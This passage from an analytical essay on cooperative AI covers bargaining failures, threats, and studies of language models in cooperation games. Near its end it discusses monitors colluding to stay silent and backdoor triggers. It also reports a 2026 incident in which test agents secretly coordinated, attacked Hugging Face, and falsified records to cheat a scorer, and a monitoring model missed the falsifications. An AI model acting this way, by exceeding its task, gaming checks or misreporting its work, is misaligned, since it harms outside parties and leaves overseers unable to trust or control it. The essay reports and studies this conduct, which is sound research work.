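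Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B having bound itself. A expects 60 − 30*p* if it binds itself too, and 50 − 10*p* if it stays flexible, so binding itself is better when *p* is below one half. If each delegate thinks the other will probably stay flexible, both make the demand and both lose. Clifton points out that better ways of making promises don't remove this danger, because each side still has to choose without knowing what the other will choose. A promise with an escape clause may help, such as one that sends incompatible demands to a further round of bargaining.

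The delegates might also make incompatible demands because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose a fight would cost A 35 and B only 5, and both know this. A expects 15 from fighting and B expects 45, so avoiding the fight again saves 40 units. One fair solution is to split the prize equally, 50 each. Another is to split the savings equally, giving each 20 more than it expects from fighting, or 35 for A and 65 for B. Both delegates would do better under either deal than by fighting. But if A's company has trained it to insist on an equal split of the prize, and B's company has trained it to insist on an equal split of the savings, they will fight.

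In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied this problem by training small learning agents separately, as rival companies might, and then having them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable agreements, they did slightly worse than agents trained together, even if both had learned the same standard of fairness. They did much worse if one had learned to maximise the total payoff and the other had learned to value equality as well. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid, some treated a partner's attempt to even out the payoffs as cheating and punished it.

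The team then gave agents several standards and let them switch when they noticed that a partner was using a different one. In the simpler of two bargaining games, coordination failed only when the two agents had no standard in common. However, an agent that accepts either standard ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. Flexibility prevents conflict but makes an agent easier to exploit, and Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental.

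These agents were tiny compared with today's language models. They knew each other's payoffs exactly and switched standards according to a hand-written rule. The experiment therefore shows how fair-minded agents can fail to agree, but not how often today's language models would.

### Is alignment sufficient, or even necessary?

Dafoe says in the interview that solving alignment isn't sufficient for a good outcome. He also says it isn't necessary, which he calls an even stronger claim.

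To show that alignment isn't enough, Dafoe imagines a world that has solved alignment but where the great powers remain rivals, each building powerful systems that serve its own interests against the others'. The prize example supports the same point, since both delegates are perfectly aligned but can still waste 40 of the 100 units.

Few operators want a ruinous fight, so an aligned system that asked its operator before doing anything destructive would avoid conflicts that start because it has misunderstood what the operator wants. Asking wouldn't help when the operator faces the same choice as the delegate. In the example with private information, A's owner would also prefer 57.5 to 55 and approve the low offer. There may also be no time to ask in a fast-moving crisis. Dafoe is right about this half of the claim, although alignment would still remove some causes of conflict, such as aggression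 that no operator asked for.

For the other half, Dafoe imagines that alignment is 90% solved. The systems behave as intended within certain limits, and everybody knows not to trust them beyond them. A world that could coordinate would then use AI only where it was safe. A well-coordinated world could even manage without alignment, by not building powerful systems until it knew how to control them.

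In practice, this depends on knowing where the limits are. If a system can hide its misalignment, every government could agree on the same wrong limit. Every developer also has to respect the limit. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is only 36%.

The coordination in Dafoe's example is also between people and governments, which is different from cooperative AI. AI systems that are good at finding agreements might help them coordinate, but people would have to trust the systems' advice, and that requires a good deal of alignment. The example is a strong reason to work on coordination as well as alignment, but a much weaker reason to think that cooperative skill in AI could replace alignment.

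### Threats and large-scale suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk has another reason to care about conflict, which is that it tries to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Such suffering could come from malice, accidents or conflict, and the Center considers conflict among the most important and neglected causes. It is especially worried about threats against altruistic values. An extortionist can pressure an agent that cares about others by threatening to make them suffer, and may carry out the threat if the agent refuses. The Center sees the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats already are, and expects powerful AI to make them more dangerous.

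Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covers credible promises, peaceful ways to bargain, the behaviour of current systems and the role of human overseers. One of its less familiar ideas is the surrogate goal. Designers would make a system respond to a threat against something unimportant exactly as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. In Clifton's example, an extortionist could get just as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. For this to work, the extortionist has to believe that the system will respond in the same way, and it needs some reason to choose the harmless target.

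Clifton is also concerned about systems that want conflict, or mind it too little. In the original prize example, suppose each delegate is spiteful and counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. Each then needs at least 43.3 units, instead of 30, to prefer a deal to a fight. The range of splits both would accept shrinks from 40 units to about 13. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, an equal split is the only deal that neither finds worse than fighting.

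Training could produce spite by accident. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by harming the others, even if its own score also drops somewhat. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward this. This work concerns a system's disposition, so the Center's programme covers more than improving cooperative skill.

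How much this matters depends on one's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* describes more cooperative AI as valuable to everyone who wants to influence the long-run future. The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, only partly agreed. The editor argued that an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to make them suffer, so threats and conflict are the most plausible route to the worst s-risks, and it makes sense for people who give suffering overwhelming weight to study them. For others, the editor expected more from safety research aimed directly at indifferent AI, because that failure seemed both more likely and easier to work on. This seems right. Anyone mainly worried about extinction can still support cooperative AI, but their case has to rest on the dangers of war and failed coordination.

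### Would more skill mean less conflict?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions for this work to be useful. One is that systems that can start a harmful conflict won't always be able to avoid it. The prize example gives several reasons to believe this. But it doesn't follow that making systems better at cooperation will reduce the harm.

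Clifton says it isn't clear that getting better at making promises and proving private information would reduce the total losses from conflict. The two delegates that each demanded 60 fought because they could commit to their demands. Without that ability, they would have settled on 50 each. Even if perfect skill would eliminate a problem, a small improvement might make the problem worse, for instance by making threats more credible.

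Better understanding can also make conflict more likely. Powell describes how British leaders in the 1930s were unsure what would satisfy Hitler and made one concession after another. As they learned more, they became convinced that they couldn't accept what he wanted, and war became more likely. In the simple bargaining model, more information always helps because some deal is always acceptable to both sides. But in a case like this one, the only acceptable deals may be ones that nobody can enforce.

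The best reply is that researchers can choose which cooperative skills to improve. Helping systems recognise a different standard of fairness, or think carefully before making binding commitments, is less risky than giving them stronger ways to commit themselves. Systems that mediate between people also look promising. Dafoe describes Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which uses language models to summarise a group's political views and write a statement that its members can support. The researchers reported that it did this better than people hired for the same task. Finding common ground in a discussion is much easier than settling a dispute between armed rivals, but it improves cooperation without making threats or promises more binding.

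So the third premise is convincing for some skills and doubtful for others. A project that improves only the ability to make commitments needs a separate argument that the systems will use this ability mostly to keep agreements.

### Will early work still matter later?

The fourth premise is an uncertain judgment about timing. Systems may learn to cooperate by default as they become more capable. If aligned AI assistants can soon do research much faster than people, they could solve the cooperation problems that remain. It might then be better to work on alignment now and leave research on bargaining to the assistants.

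Clifton answers that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other's workings or design successors that everyone trusts. Even if they could build such successors, they might not take the time while a rival was catching up. They could also make irreversible commitments during this period. If so, help from advanced assistants would come too late for the first serious disputes.

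This suggests doing the work that can't wait. Clifton proposes instructing the people who oversee AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. This would aim to give early systems a good enough start to work out the harder bargaining problems themselves. Removing training environments that reward spite is similarly urgent, because developers have to do it before they train the systems.

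Other early work may not last. Methods designed for the small agents of 2021 may be useless for today's models, and today's methods could be out of date within a year or two. Benchmarks and test environments may last longer, because developers can reuse them on later systems. Dafoe says the Cooperative AI Foundation has found them a high-leverage area, since they give research groups a shared target. But a benchmark improves future systems only if developers try to do well on it, and a popular one may encourage the same competition that makes other evaluations a source of capabilities externalities. The field has also grown. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the Foundation's first technical report, has more than 40 authors.

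As with other safety work, the value of starting early also depends on what happens in the time gained. Here the benefit comes from better handling of disputes that AI systems would otherwise have mishandled in that time. It could be very small if nobody uses the systems for important negotiations that soon, or enormous if one of the disputes is over who controls the most powerful AI.

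## Whether AI systems become cooperative as they become more capable

If AI systems will learn to cooperate anyway as they become more capable, early research on cooperation adds little, and any acceleration of AI progress it causes gains us almost nothing in return.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe calls the extreme version of this possibility the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". On this view, cooperative skill keeps growing with general capability until AGIs can solve the world's coordination problems. People could then concentrate on safety and alignment and leave trade wars and climate change to the AGIs, provided the AGIs didn't use that skill against people. Dafoe thinks many people initially expect AI to be better at cooperating than humans are. But the skill could also level off well before AI can solve coordination problems on that scale, and AI systems could even be worse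 at cooperating with each other than people are.

### Would capable systems trust each other?

Apart from the commercial pressure to build agents that work well with others, AI systems have some advantages over people in cooperating. Wiblin points out that they can negotiate at far greater length than people would bother to. Copies of a model are also identical, so one copy's record is evidence about all of them. For example, a developer could run a model through many old disputes, publish its decisions, and offer it as a mediator to both sides of a new dispute.

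The story Dafoe finds most compelling comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Two rival systems build a third together, each checks that the other hasn't secretly biased it, and both hand it the power to decide. Neither side could then break the agreement, so this would solve the commitment problem.

One reason for doubt is that people have a lot in common that AI systems might not share. People share a biology and much of their culture, can read each other's faces, and want a fairly narrow range of things. The governments of two democracies can also read each other's newspapers. An AI system's goals could be much stranger. For example, most people dislike all-or-nothing gambles. If a company had a 50% chance of doubling in value and a 50% chance of losing everything, an owner whose satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth would give up half the company to avoid the gamble. An AI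 system that values every dollar equally would give up nothing. Fear of such gambles makes people more willing to settle disputes, and an AI system might not have that fear.

AI systems may also be more opaque to each other than people are. Interpretability tools might let one negotiator read the inner workings of another, but neither side would want its rival to do that. Even if both agreed, they might miss a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that a developer has trained into a model so that a particular phrase makes it behave completely differently. Dafoe notes that a subtle trigger could change the meaning of everything the other side had read. Even a long track record of fair decisions wouldn't rule out a trigger, because the phrase that activates it may never have been tried. Shulman's proposal has the same weakness, since each side has to be sure that the third system contains no trigger.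 Greater capability helps with both finding and hiding triggers, so it isn't obvious that more capable systems would trust each other more.

Wiblin also raised a simpler reason for optimism, that today's assistants already seem very cooperative. Dafoe answered that they seem nice, but they mostly talk to one user at a time and rarely have to solve a cooperation problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, invites work on how cooperative skill arises. Most experiments so far measure a mixture of skill and disposition.

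### Early tests with armies and fish

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power, and only one can win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring to make lasting cooperation possible. Each year, a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds, minus one for every military unit. A country with five centres and five armies earns nothing, but it would earn four points if it disbanded four of the armies. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

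The team tested six language models in five games each, with copies of one model playing all seven countries. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved more welfare than players who moved at random, but many of the others didn't. Larger models tended to do better, but some of the weaker ones struggled to play the game at all, so their low scores may be weak evidence about how cooperative they are.

The researchers then let one player behave peacefully until the others had disarmed, after which it switched to a program trained for conquest. A single player doing this could profit at the others' expense. The models were skilled enough to reach a good arrangement but not to defend it. They kept disarming beside an aggressive neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to it.

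*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could share a resource without destroying it. In one scenario of its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so together they can safely catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each. If each takes 12, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. They catch 160 tons in total, compared with the 600 they could have caught over a year. Even a selfish agent has a reason to prevent this, so success depends heavily on foresight and negotiation, and less on kindness.

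The agents could talk to each other after each catch. Each model was run five times in each of three scenarios. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in eight of its 15 runs, while most models never did. More capable models seemed to be better at sustaining the resource, and a model's ability to form beliefs about the other agents was closely related to how long its group survived.

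Groups also lasted significantly longer when Piatti and colleagues told the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But cooperation broke down more often when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of successful runs fell from 53% to 33%.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Newer models reason at length before they answer, which ought to help with foresight. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) compared such models with conventional ones in a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Each agent also received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members.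 If all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so each gains by keeping its tokens, even though all of them do better if everyone contributes.

The conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them free-rode, which the study defines as giving five tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people gave in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 and free-rode 69% of the time. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave between 9.3 and 12.6 across three settings.

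The prompts didn't tell the agents what to aim for, so the game mainly measures their disposition. But it also measures skill, because the free-riders did badly even for themselves. The o1-mini agents earned 597 tokens each over the whole game, about what they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed, while the GPT-4o agents earned 721 each.

It's less clear that reasoning was the cause. Reasoning models also differ from conventional ones in the rest of their training, and o3-mini contributed more as it reasoned for longer. The researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at its highest setting and one of o1-preview, so neither figure is reliable. When they reworded the game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the basic difference between cooperation and defection remained. This suggests that the difference comes largely from training.

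*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) provides a cleaner test because it changes only the amount of reasoning. It had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game in groups of four, 100 times per condition. Prompting the model to reason in five or six steps cut cooperation by about 60%, and at 15 steps it cooperated only a third of the time.

But players in a single round with no conversation have no agreement to find or keep. Free-riding is the best choice for a selfish player, and the extra steps may have helped the model work this out. The result is therefore good evidence about the model's disposition but very little evidence about its skill. Reasoning about the other player can have the opposite effect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that significantly improved coordination by making a model predict its partner's move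 before choosing its own.

### Helping when it costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation in a setting where even a selfish agent had no reason to free-ride. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep their own copy, and the instructions told all of them to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting.

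Of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with 79% of that total, while OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%. Performance had almost no correlation with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. But with only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability.

To separate skill from willingness, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system automatically answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When the system made all the requests and left o3 to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, which helps explain the low score. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

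The same test is less convincing for o3-mini. When the model made its own requests, it answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the maximum, but it reached only 17% when the system made the requests. Perfect requests shouldn't make a cooperative model do worse. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many at once, in which case it failed for lack of skill.

Small changes improved the results a lot. Paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it sent nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the best procedure doubled GPT-5-mini's. So the poor results partly reflect how the models interpreted a general instruction to cooperate. A company running a team of agents could fix much of this easily, but rival companies might not want their agents to share so freely.

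The largest test of skill with unfamiliar partners can't show whether more capable models cooperate better, because every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the test, a contest in which 25 teams wrote code to guide this model through new social situations. The agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated an alliance between two villages, and they averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

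Scenarios that called for persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour were among the hardest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline designed to act rationally, so clever code around a weak model didn't help much. Several participants said their agents had done far better on the practice scenarios, which suggests the agents had learned those scenarios rather than a general skill.

### Disposition changes from one model to the next

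*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers far more models than the other studies. It reports almost 52,000 trials in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games, including auctions, bargaining games and several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models scored similarly, between 0.62 and 0.85, on coordination games, which need skill but little generosity. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer's identity predicted a model's cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

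Affonso also sees signs that larger models cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with about 70% for its larger models. But the smaller models played against each other as well as against fixed programs, while most of the larger ones played only against the programs. Some of the gap may come from this difference in opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% of the time after its partner had defected, so the cooperation rate of a model like this depends heavily on whom it plays.

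Models with similar scores can also cooperate for very different reasons. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

Keeping promises is another part of disposition. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they and the other players had publicly announced in six kinds of one-shot game, then let the models choose in private. The models broke their announcements in 57% of scenarios, usually to their own advantage and mostly without mentioning the breach in their reasoning. Most models had rates between 54% and 68%, so a strong effect of capability is unlikely.

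Breaking an announcement isn't always harmful. If everyone has said they will go to a bar that is pleasant only when it's half empty, someone who stays at home helps the others. The researchers also wrote the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break one it made itself, but a model may not treat a statement it never made as a promise.

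### Comparing stronger and weaker models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model share a pool of money that doubles each round, up to a limit. In one version, the copies have equal power. In another, one copy is a "king" who moves last and can take everything that remains. With equal power, five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, preserved the pool in all five runs.

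These results don't by themselves show progress since GovSim, because the new game is easier. GPT-4o also succeeded every time, compared with only 53% of the time in GovSim. In the new game, taking another $3 earns an agent one point but immediately reduces its share of what is left by 0.75 points, whereas a fisher in GovSim keeps all of any extra catch. With a king, most of these models failed in every run of the new game.

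*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found a similar contrast with newer small models. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano preserved the resource in every run of one game and in no runs of other versions.

The other study, *The Memory Curse* (2026), varied how many past rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma a model could see. The open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with one round of history and 25% with 80 rounds.

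Because the games differ so much, the best comparisons are between two models in the same test:

| Study | What it measured | Weaker or older model | Stronger or newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Runs in which the resource lasted | Claude 3 Haiku: 0% | Claude 3 Opus: 47% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Share of possible tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 79% |
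| Affonso | Cooperation rate | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 57% |
| *The Memory Curse* | Cooperation with 80 rounds of history | GPT-OSS-20B: 25% | GPT-OSS-120B: 100% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Average contribution out of 20 tokens | GPT-4o: 13.7 | o1-preview: 9.2 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Share of possible tasks completed | o3-mini: 50% | o3: 17% |
| Affonso | Cooperation rate | GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-5 Mini: 6% |
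| Borah | Runs in which the pool survived a king | GPT-4o: 100% | GPT-5: 0% |

In the first four rows the stronger model did better, and in the last four it did worse. All four declines are between OpenAI models, but the stronger model did better in the GPT-OSS pair, also from OpenAI, and GPT-4o did far better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini under a king. These pairs aren't a random sample, and some rest on only a few runs. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a cooperative disposition comes automatically with capability. Differences in training are a better explanation, although none of these studies tested it by changing a model's training.

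Skill at cooperating is more closely linked to capability than the disposition to cooperate is. More capable models generally did better at the early tests of foresight and negotiation, and the models in Affonso's study were all fairly good at coordination. Developers may therefore get much of the skill by default, while the disposition varies widely from one release to the next.

### What these games leave out

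The same model can look cooperative in one study and hostile in another. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous contributor in the public goods game, and it always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Memory Curse*. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated, and more often after its partner defected. The opponents, rules and wording all differed, so we can't predict from any single figure how this model would behave when negotiating for someone.

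A deployed agent would also have an owner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Affonso used, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator in the last round therefore gets its owner 2 points fewer than it could have. The test counts this as cooperation, but the owner might call it disloyalty. An agent that always defects is no better as a delegate, because two of them get 10 points each over ten rounds when they could have had 30. A good delegate would get as close to 30 as it could without letting its partner exploit it, and a cooperation rate doesn't measure how well an agent does this.

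Stating the payoffs also removes much of the difficulty of a real dispute, where an agent has to work out what its owner wants, guess what the other side would accept, and decide whether to believe what that side says. A game in which everyone knows the payoffs can't test how well agents handle such private information. Most of these experiments also used copies of one model on every side. Rival companies would often use different models, which might not share a standard of fairness.

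The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis relies on abilities that none of these experiments gave the agents. They couldn't inspect each other's inner workings, consult the record of identical copies or build a trusted third system. The experiments also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about what AGIs could eventually do, but much better evidence about the next few years, when companies may use agents to negotiate before anyone has made those methods work. A more useful test would give models from different developers private instructions from rival owners, let them negotiate freely, and check whether both owners ended up better off than without a deal.

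## How cooperative skill can serve coercion, exclusion and collusion

A deal can leave both owners better off and still do harm, because it may hurt other people or because one owner accepted it only under threat. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues described three ways in which cooperative skill could do harm. Agents may cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. The abilities that help them cooperate also help them threaten and deceive. And cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry, so it may be hard to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to punish and compete.

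### Agreements that hurt outsiders

Suppose two companies sell a product that costs them 20 a unit to make, and at any price *P* customers buy 100 − *P* units. If competition pushes the price down to 20, the companies make no profit, and customers gain 3,200 in total, measured as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. If the companies agree to charge 60 instead, they sell 40 units and share a profit of 1,600, while the customers' gain falls by 2,400, to 800.

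Two pricing agents that colluded on prices would have shown real cooperative skill. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing programs could make such collusion more likely, even if the companies never communicate. Other examples of harmful cooperation include students who share answers in an exam and criminals who use online reputation systems to find reliable partners.

The customers lose partly because they are worse at cooperating than the companies. If the customers could organise as easily, they could pay the companies 2,000 to keep the price at 20. The companies would then earn 400 more than by fixing prices, and the customers would keep 1,200 instead of 800. So giving customers the same skill removes the waste, but they are still much worse off than under competition.

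### Commitments used as threats

The ability to bind oneself to a promise can also be used to make a threat. When the two delegates dispute a prize of 100, a fight is worth 30 to each, and without commitments they would split the prize evenly. If delegate A can bind itself to fight unless it receives 69, delegate B has to choose between 31 and a fight worth 30, so it gives in. A then gets 19 more than it would from an even split, at B's expense.

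Nobody fights and the prize stays whole, so a test that measured only the total payoff would count this as perfect cooperation. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues wanted agents to do well only if they took opportunities for mutual gain. A 69–31 split is a mutual gain compared with a fight, but not compared with a negotiation in which A couldn't make threats, where B would do much better.

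Understanding an opponent makes extortion more profitable. Suppose A doesn't know whether a fight is worth 30 or 45 to B, and thinks both equally likely. Demanding 69 now leads to a fight half the time and earns A 49.5 on average, so A does better to demand 54, which B will accept in either case. If A could find out by running a copy of B, it would demand 69 from the weaker B and 54 from the stronger one, for an average of 61.5. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites theoretical work similarly suggesting that agents that can simulate each other may start to cooperate if distrust was the only obstacle, but that simulation can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

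Similarly, an agent that learns to send believable messages and spot lies also learns much of what it needs to deceive others.

### Cooperation that depends on punishment

Legal contracts work partly because each side agrees to be punished if it breaks them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting always gains a player 0.5, so a guaranteed fine of 0.6 is enough to make both players cooperate. But somebody has to be able and willing to impose the fine. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "second-order free riders" for players who benefit from cooperation but leave the burden of punishing cheats to others. An AI agent that never threatens anyone might therefore be pleasant to deal with but bad at sustaining cooperation among players who might cheat.

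Rivalry between groups can also promote cooperation within them. Dafoe and colleagues think it plausibly drove the major steps in the evolution of cooperation, from single cells to human societies. Rivalry is useful for training AI too, because opponents that keep improving keep posing harder problems. But training teams of agents against each other will make them good at beating other teams as well as at teamwork.

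### Is broadly shared skill good on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". Under this hypothesis, large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare broadly, after allowing for the harms. They support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

The first argument is that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while it harms outsiders only indirectly. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct gains will plausibly outweigh the indirect harms. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe compares this to trade. A new trading partnership may take business from an old partner, but global trade eventually benefits virtually everyone because each country looks for its best role.

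That defence works only for those who can take part. The price-fixing example shows that an indirect harm can be larger than the direct gain, and factory farming is a much harder case. Wiblin mentioned the argument that farm animals' suffering outweighs everything humans have gained in the industrial era. Even people who reject that conclusion can accept that animals cannot bargain for a share of the gains from human cooperation.

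Dafoe agreed that this was a good example of exclusion and saw it as a warning for people. If AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with us, we may be left behind as trading partners and decision-makers. For instance, a landlord's AI agent could compare offers from a thousand tenants' agents and let a flat before a person had finished reading the advertisement.

How bad this would be depends on whom the systems serve. If almost everyone has a loyal AI delegate, people benefit from their delegates' speed, and those without one lose out. If the systems pursue their own goals, we could all end up in the animals' position. The argument is therefore fairly convincing if AI is aligned and widely available, and weak otherwise.

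The other theoretical argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, just as two chess players who both train hard remain about equally matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up instead. Dafoe and colleagues say the cancelling applies most to coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. They think destructive abilities often cancel out too, through deterrence.

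This can fail if delegate B can also bind itself to fight unless it gets 69, and each delegate has to decide without knowing what the other has done. If *p* is the chance that the other delegate binds itself, making the demand is worth 69 − 39*p* and staying flexible is worth 50 − 19*p*, so the demand is better when *p* is below 95%. When each binds itself 95% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they fight in about 90% of disputes. Each then expects about 32, when both could have had 50 by staying flexible. They might instead reach a pattern where one always demands and the other always yields, which avoids fights but leaves the one that yields with 31.

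As evidence for deterrence, Dafoe and colleagues point out that the world hasn't seen more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons, because leaders who have them are careful with each other. But Dafoe later suggested that Cold War gambles may have carried more expected harm than the world wars. This weakens the example, because a good chance of disaster counts as a harm even if the disaster didn't happen.

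The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Tribes gave way to cities, then to territorial states and a global economy. However, a structure can outcompete others without being good for the people in it. In the interview, Dafoe says that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, even though people cooperated on a growing scale over those thousands of years. Competition between societies would explain how farming could spread without making most people better off.

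Still, people in rich countries today live far better than foragers or early farmers did, and they owe much of this to cooperation among strangers. Dafoe thinks the hypothesis is probably true. That seems reasonable as a long-run average, but the agricultural example shows that people living through the transition can still be worse off.

### When AI systems are supposed to check each other

Developers often plan to use some AI systems to watch others. Suppose any one of three monitors can raise the alarm, and each independently misses a dangerous action 10% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the monitors have agreed to stay silent, the miss rate rises to about 5.1%. Adding ten more monitors would lower it only to 5% if they joined the same agreement.

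Dafoe says collusion is probably one of the biggest downsides of cooperative AI research from a safety perspective. Developers can make collusion harder by training the monitors differently from one another, so that even if several are misaligned, they don't all have the same goals. But cooperative skill helps agents with different goals find deals. Two misaligned monitors could agree on what each would get for staying silent, and the tools that would let rival countries trust a peace agreement could help the monitors trust each other.

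Some safety researchers would therefore prefer AI that is superhuman at something like materials science but socially naive, because people could manage it more easily. Dafoe attributes this view to Soares and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dafoe answers that rapid technical progress would bring disruptions that the world can't handle unless it also gets better at cooperating. Both sides have a point, but socially naive AI may no longer be an option.

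In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

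The agents often worked well together. Some coordinated the work by assigning jobs to others, and the group reached goals that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have reached. But they also duplicated work, and some of their joint efforts broke down in conflict. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task to get information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose and sometimes pressured them heavily to volunteer.

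Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) of being surprised by this "peer altruism", in which the agents didn't free-ride and often helped their peers even when it did nothing for their own tasks. Several of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had free-ridden or withheld information in laboratory games, so selfishness in such games is poor evidence that agents won't join forces against their instructions. The case also shows that a cooperative disposition can be dangerous. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they were inclined to help each other.

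These agents were working together to defeat a check. They believed an automated scorer would read the records of their actions, and at least 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. None of the agents had the job of monitoring another, so this wasn't a case of monitors colluding. Their goals were also mostly the same, which makes cooperation much easier than when goals conflict.

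The investigation covered far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI for the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Sol missed some of the falsified records. METR thinks this was mostly because the records were complicated, and nothing in METR's account suggests that Sol was protecting other agents. But from the outside, a monitor's accidental omissions look the same as deliberate ones.

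METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If ordinary development already produces agents that can organise themselves like this, cooperative AI research probably adds less to the danger than the objection assumes. By the same reasoning, it adds less to agents' skill at cooperating, and research on preventing collusion looks more valuable.

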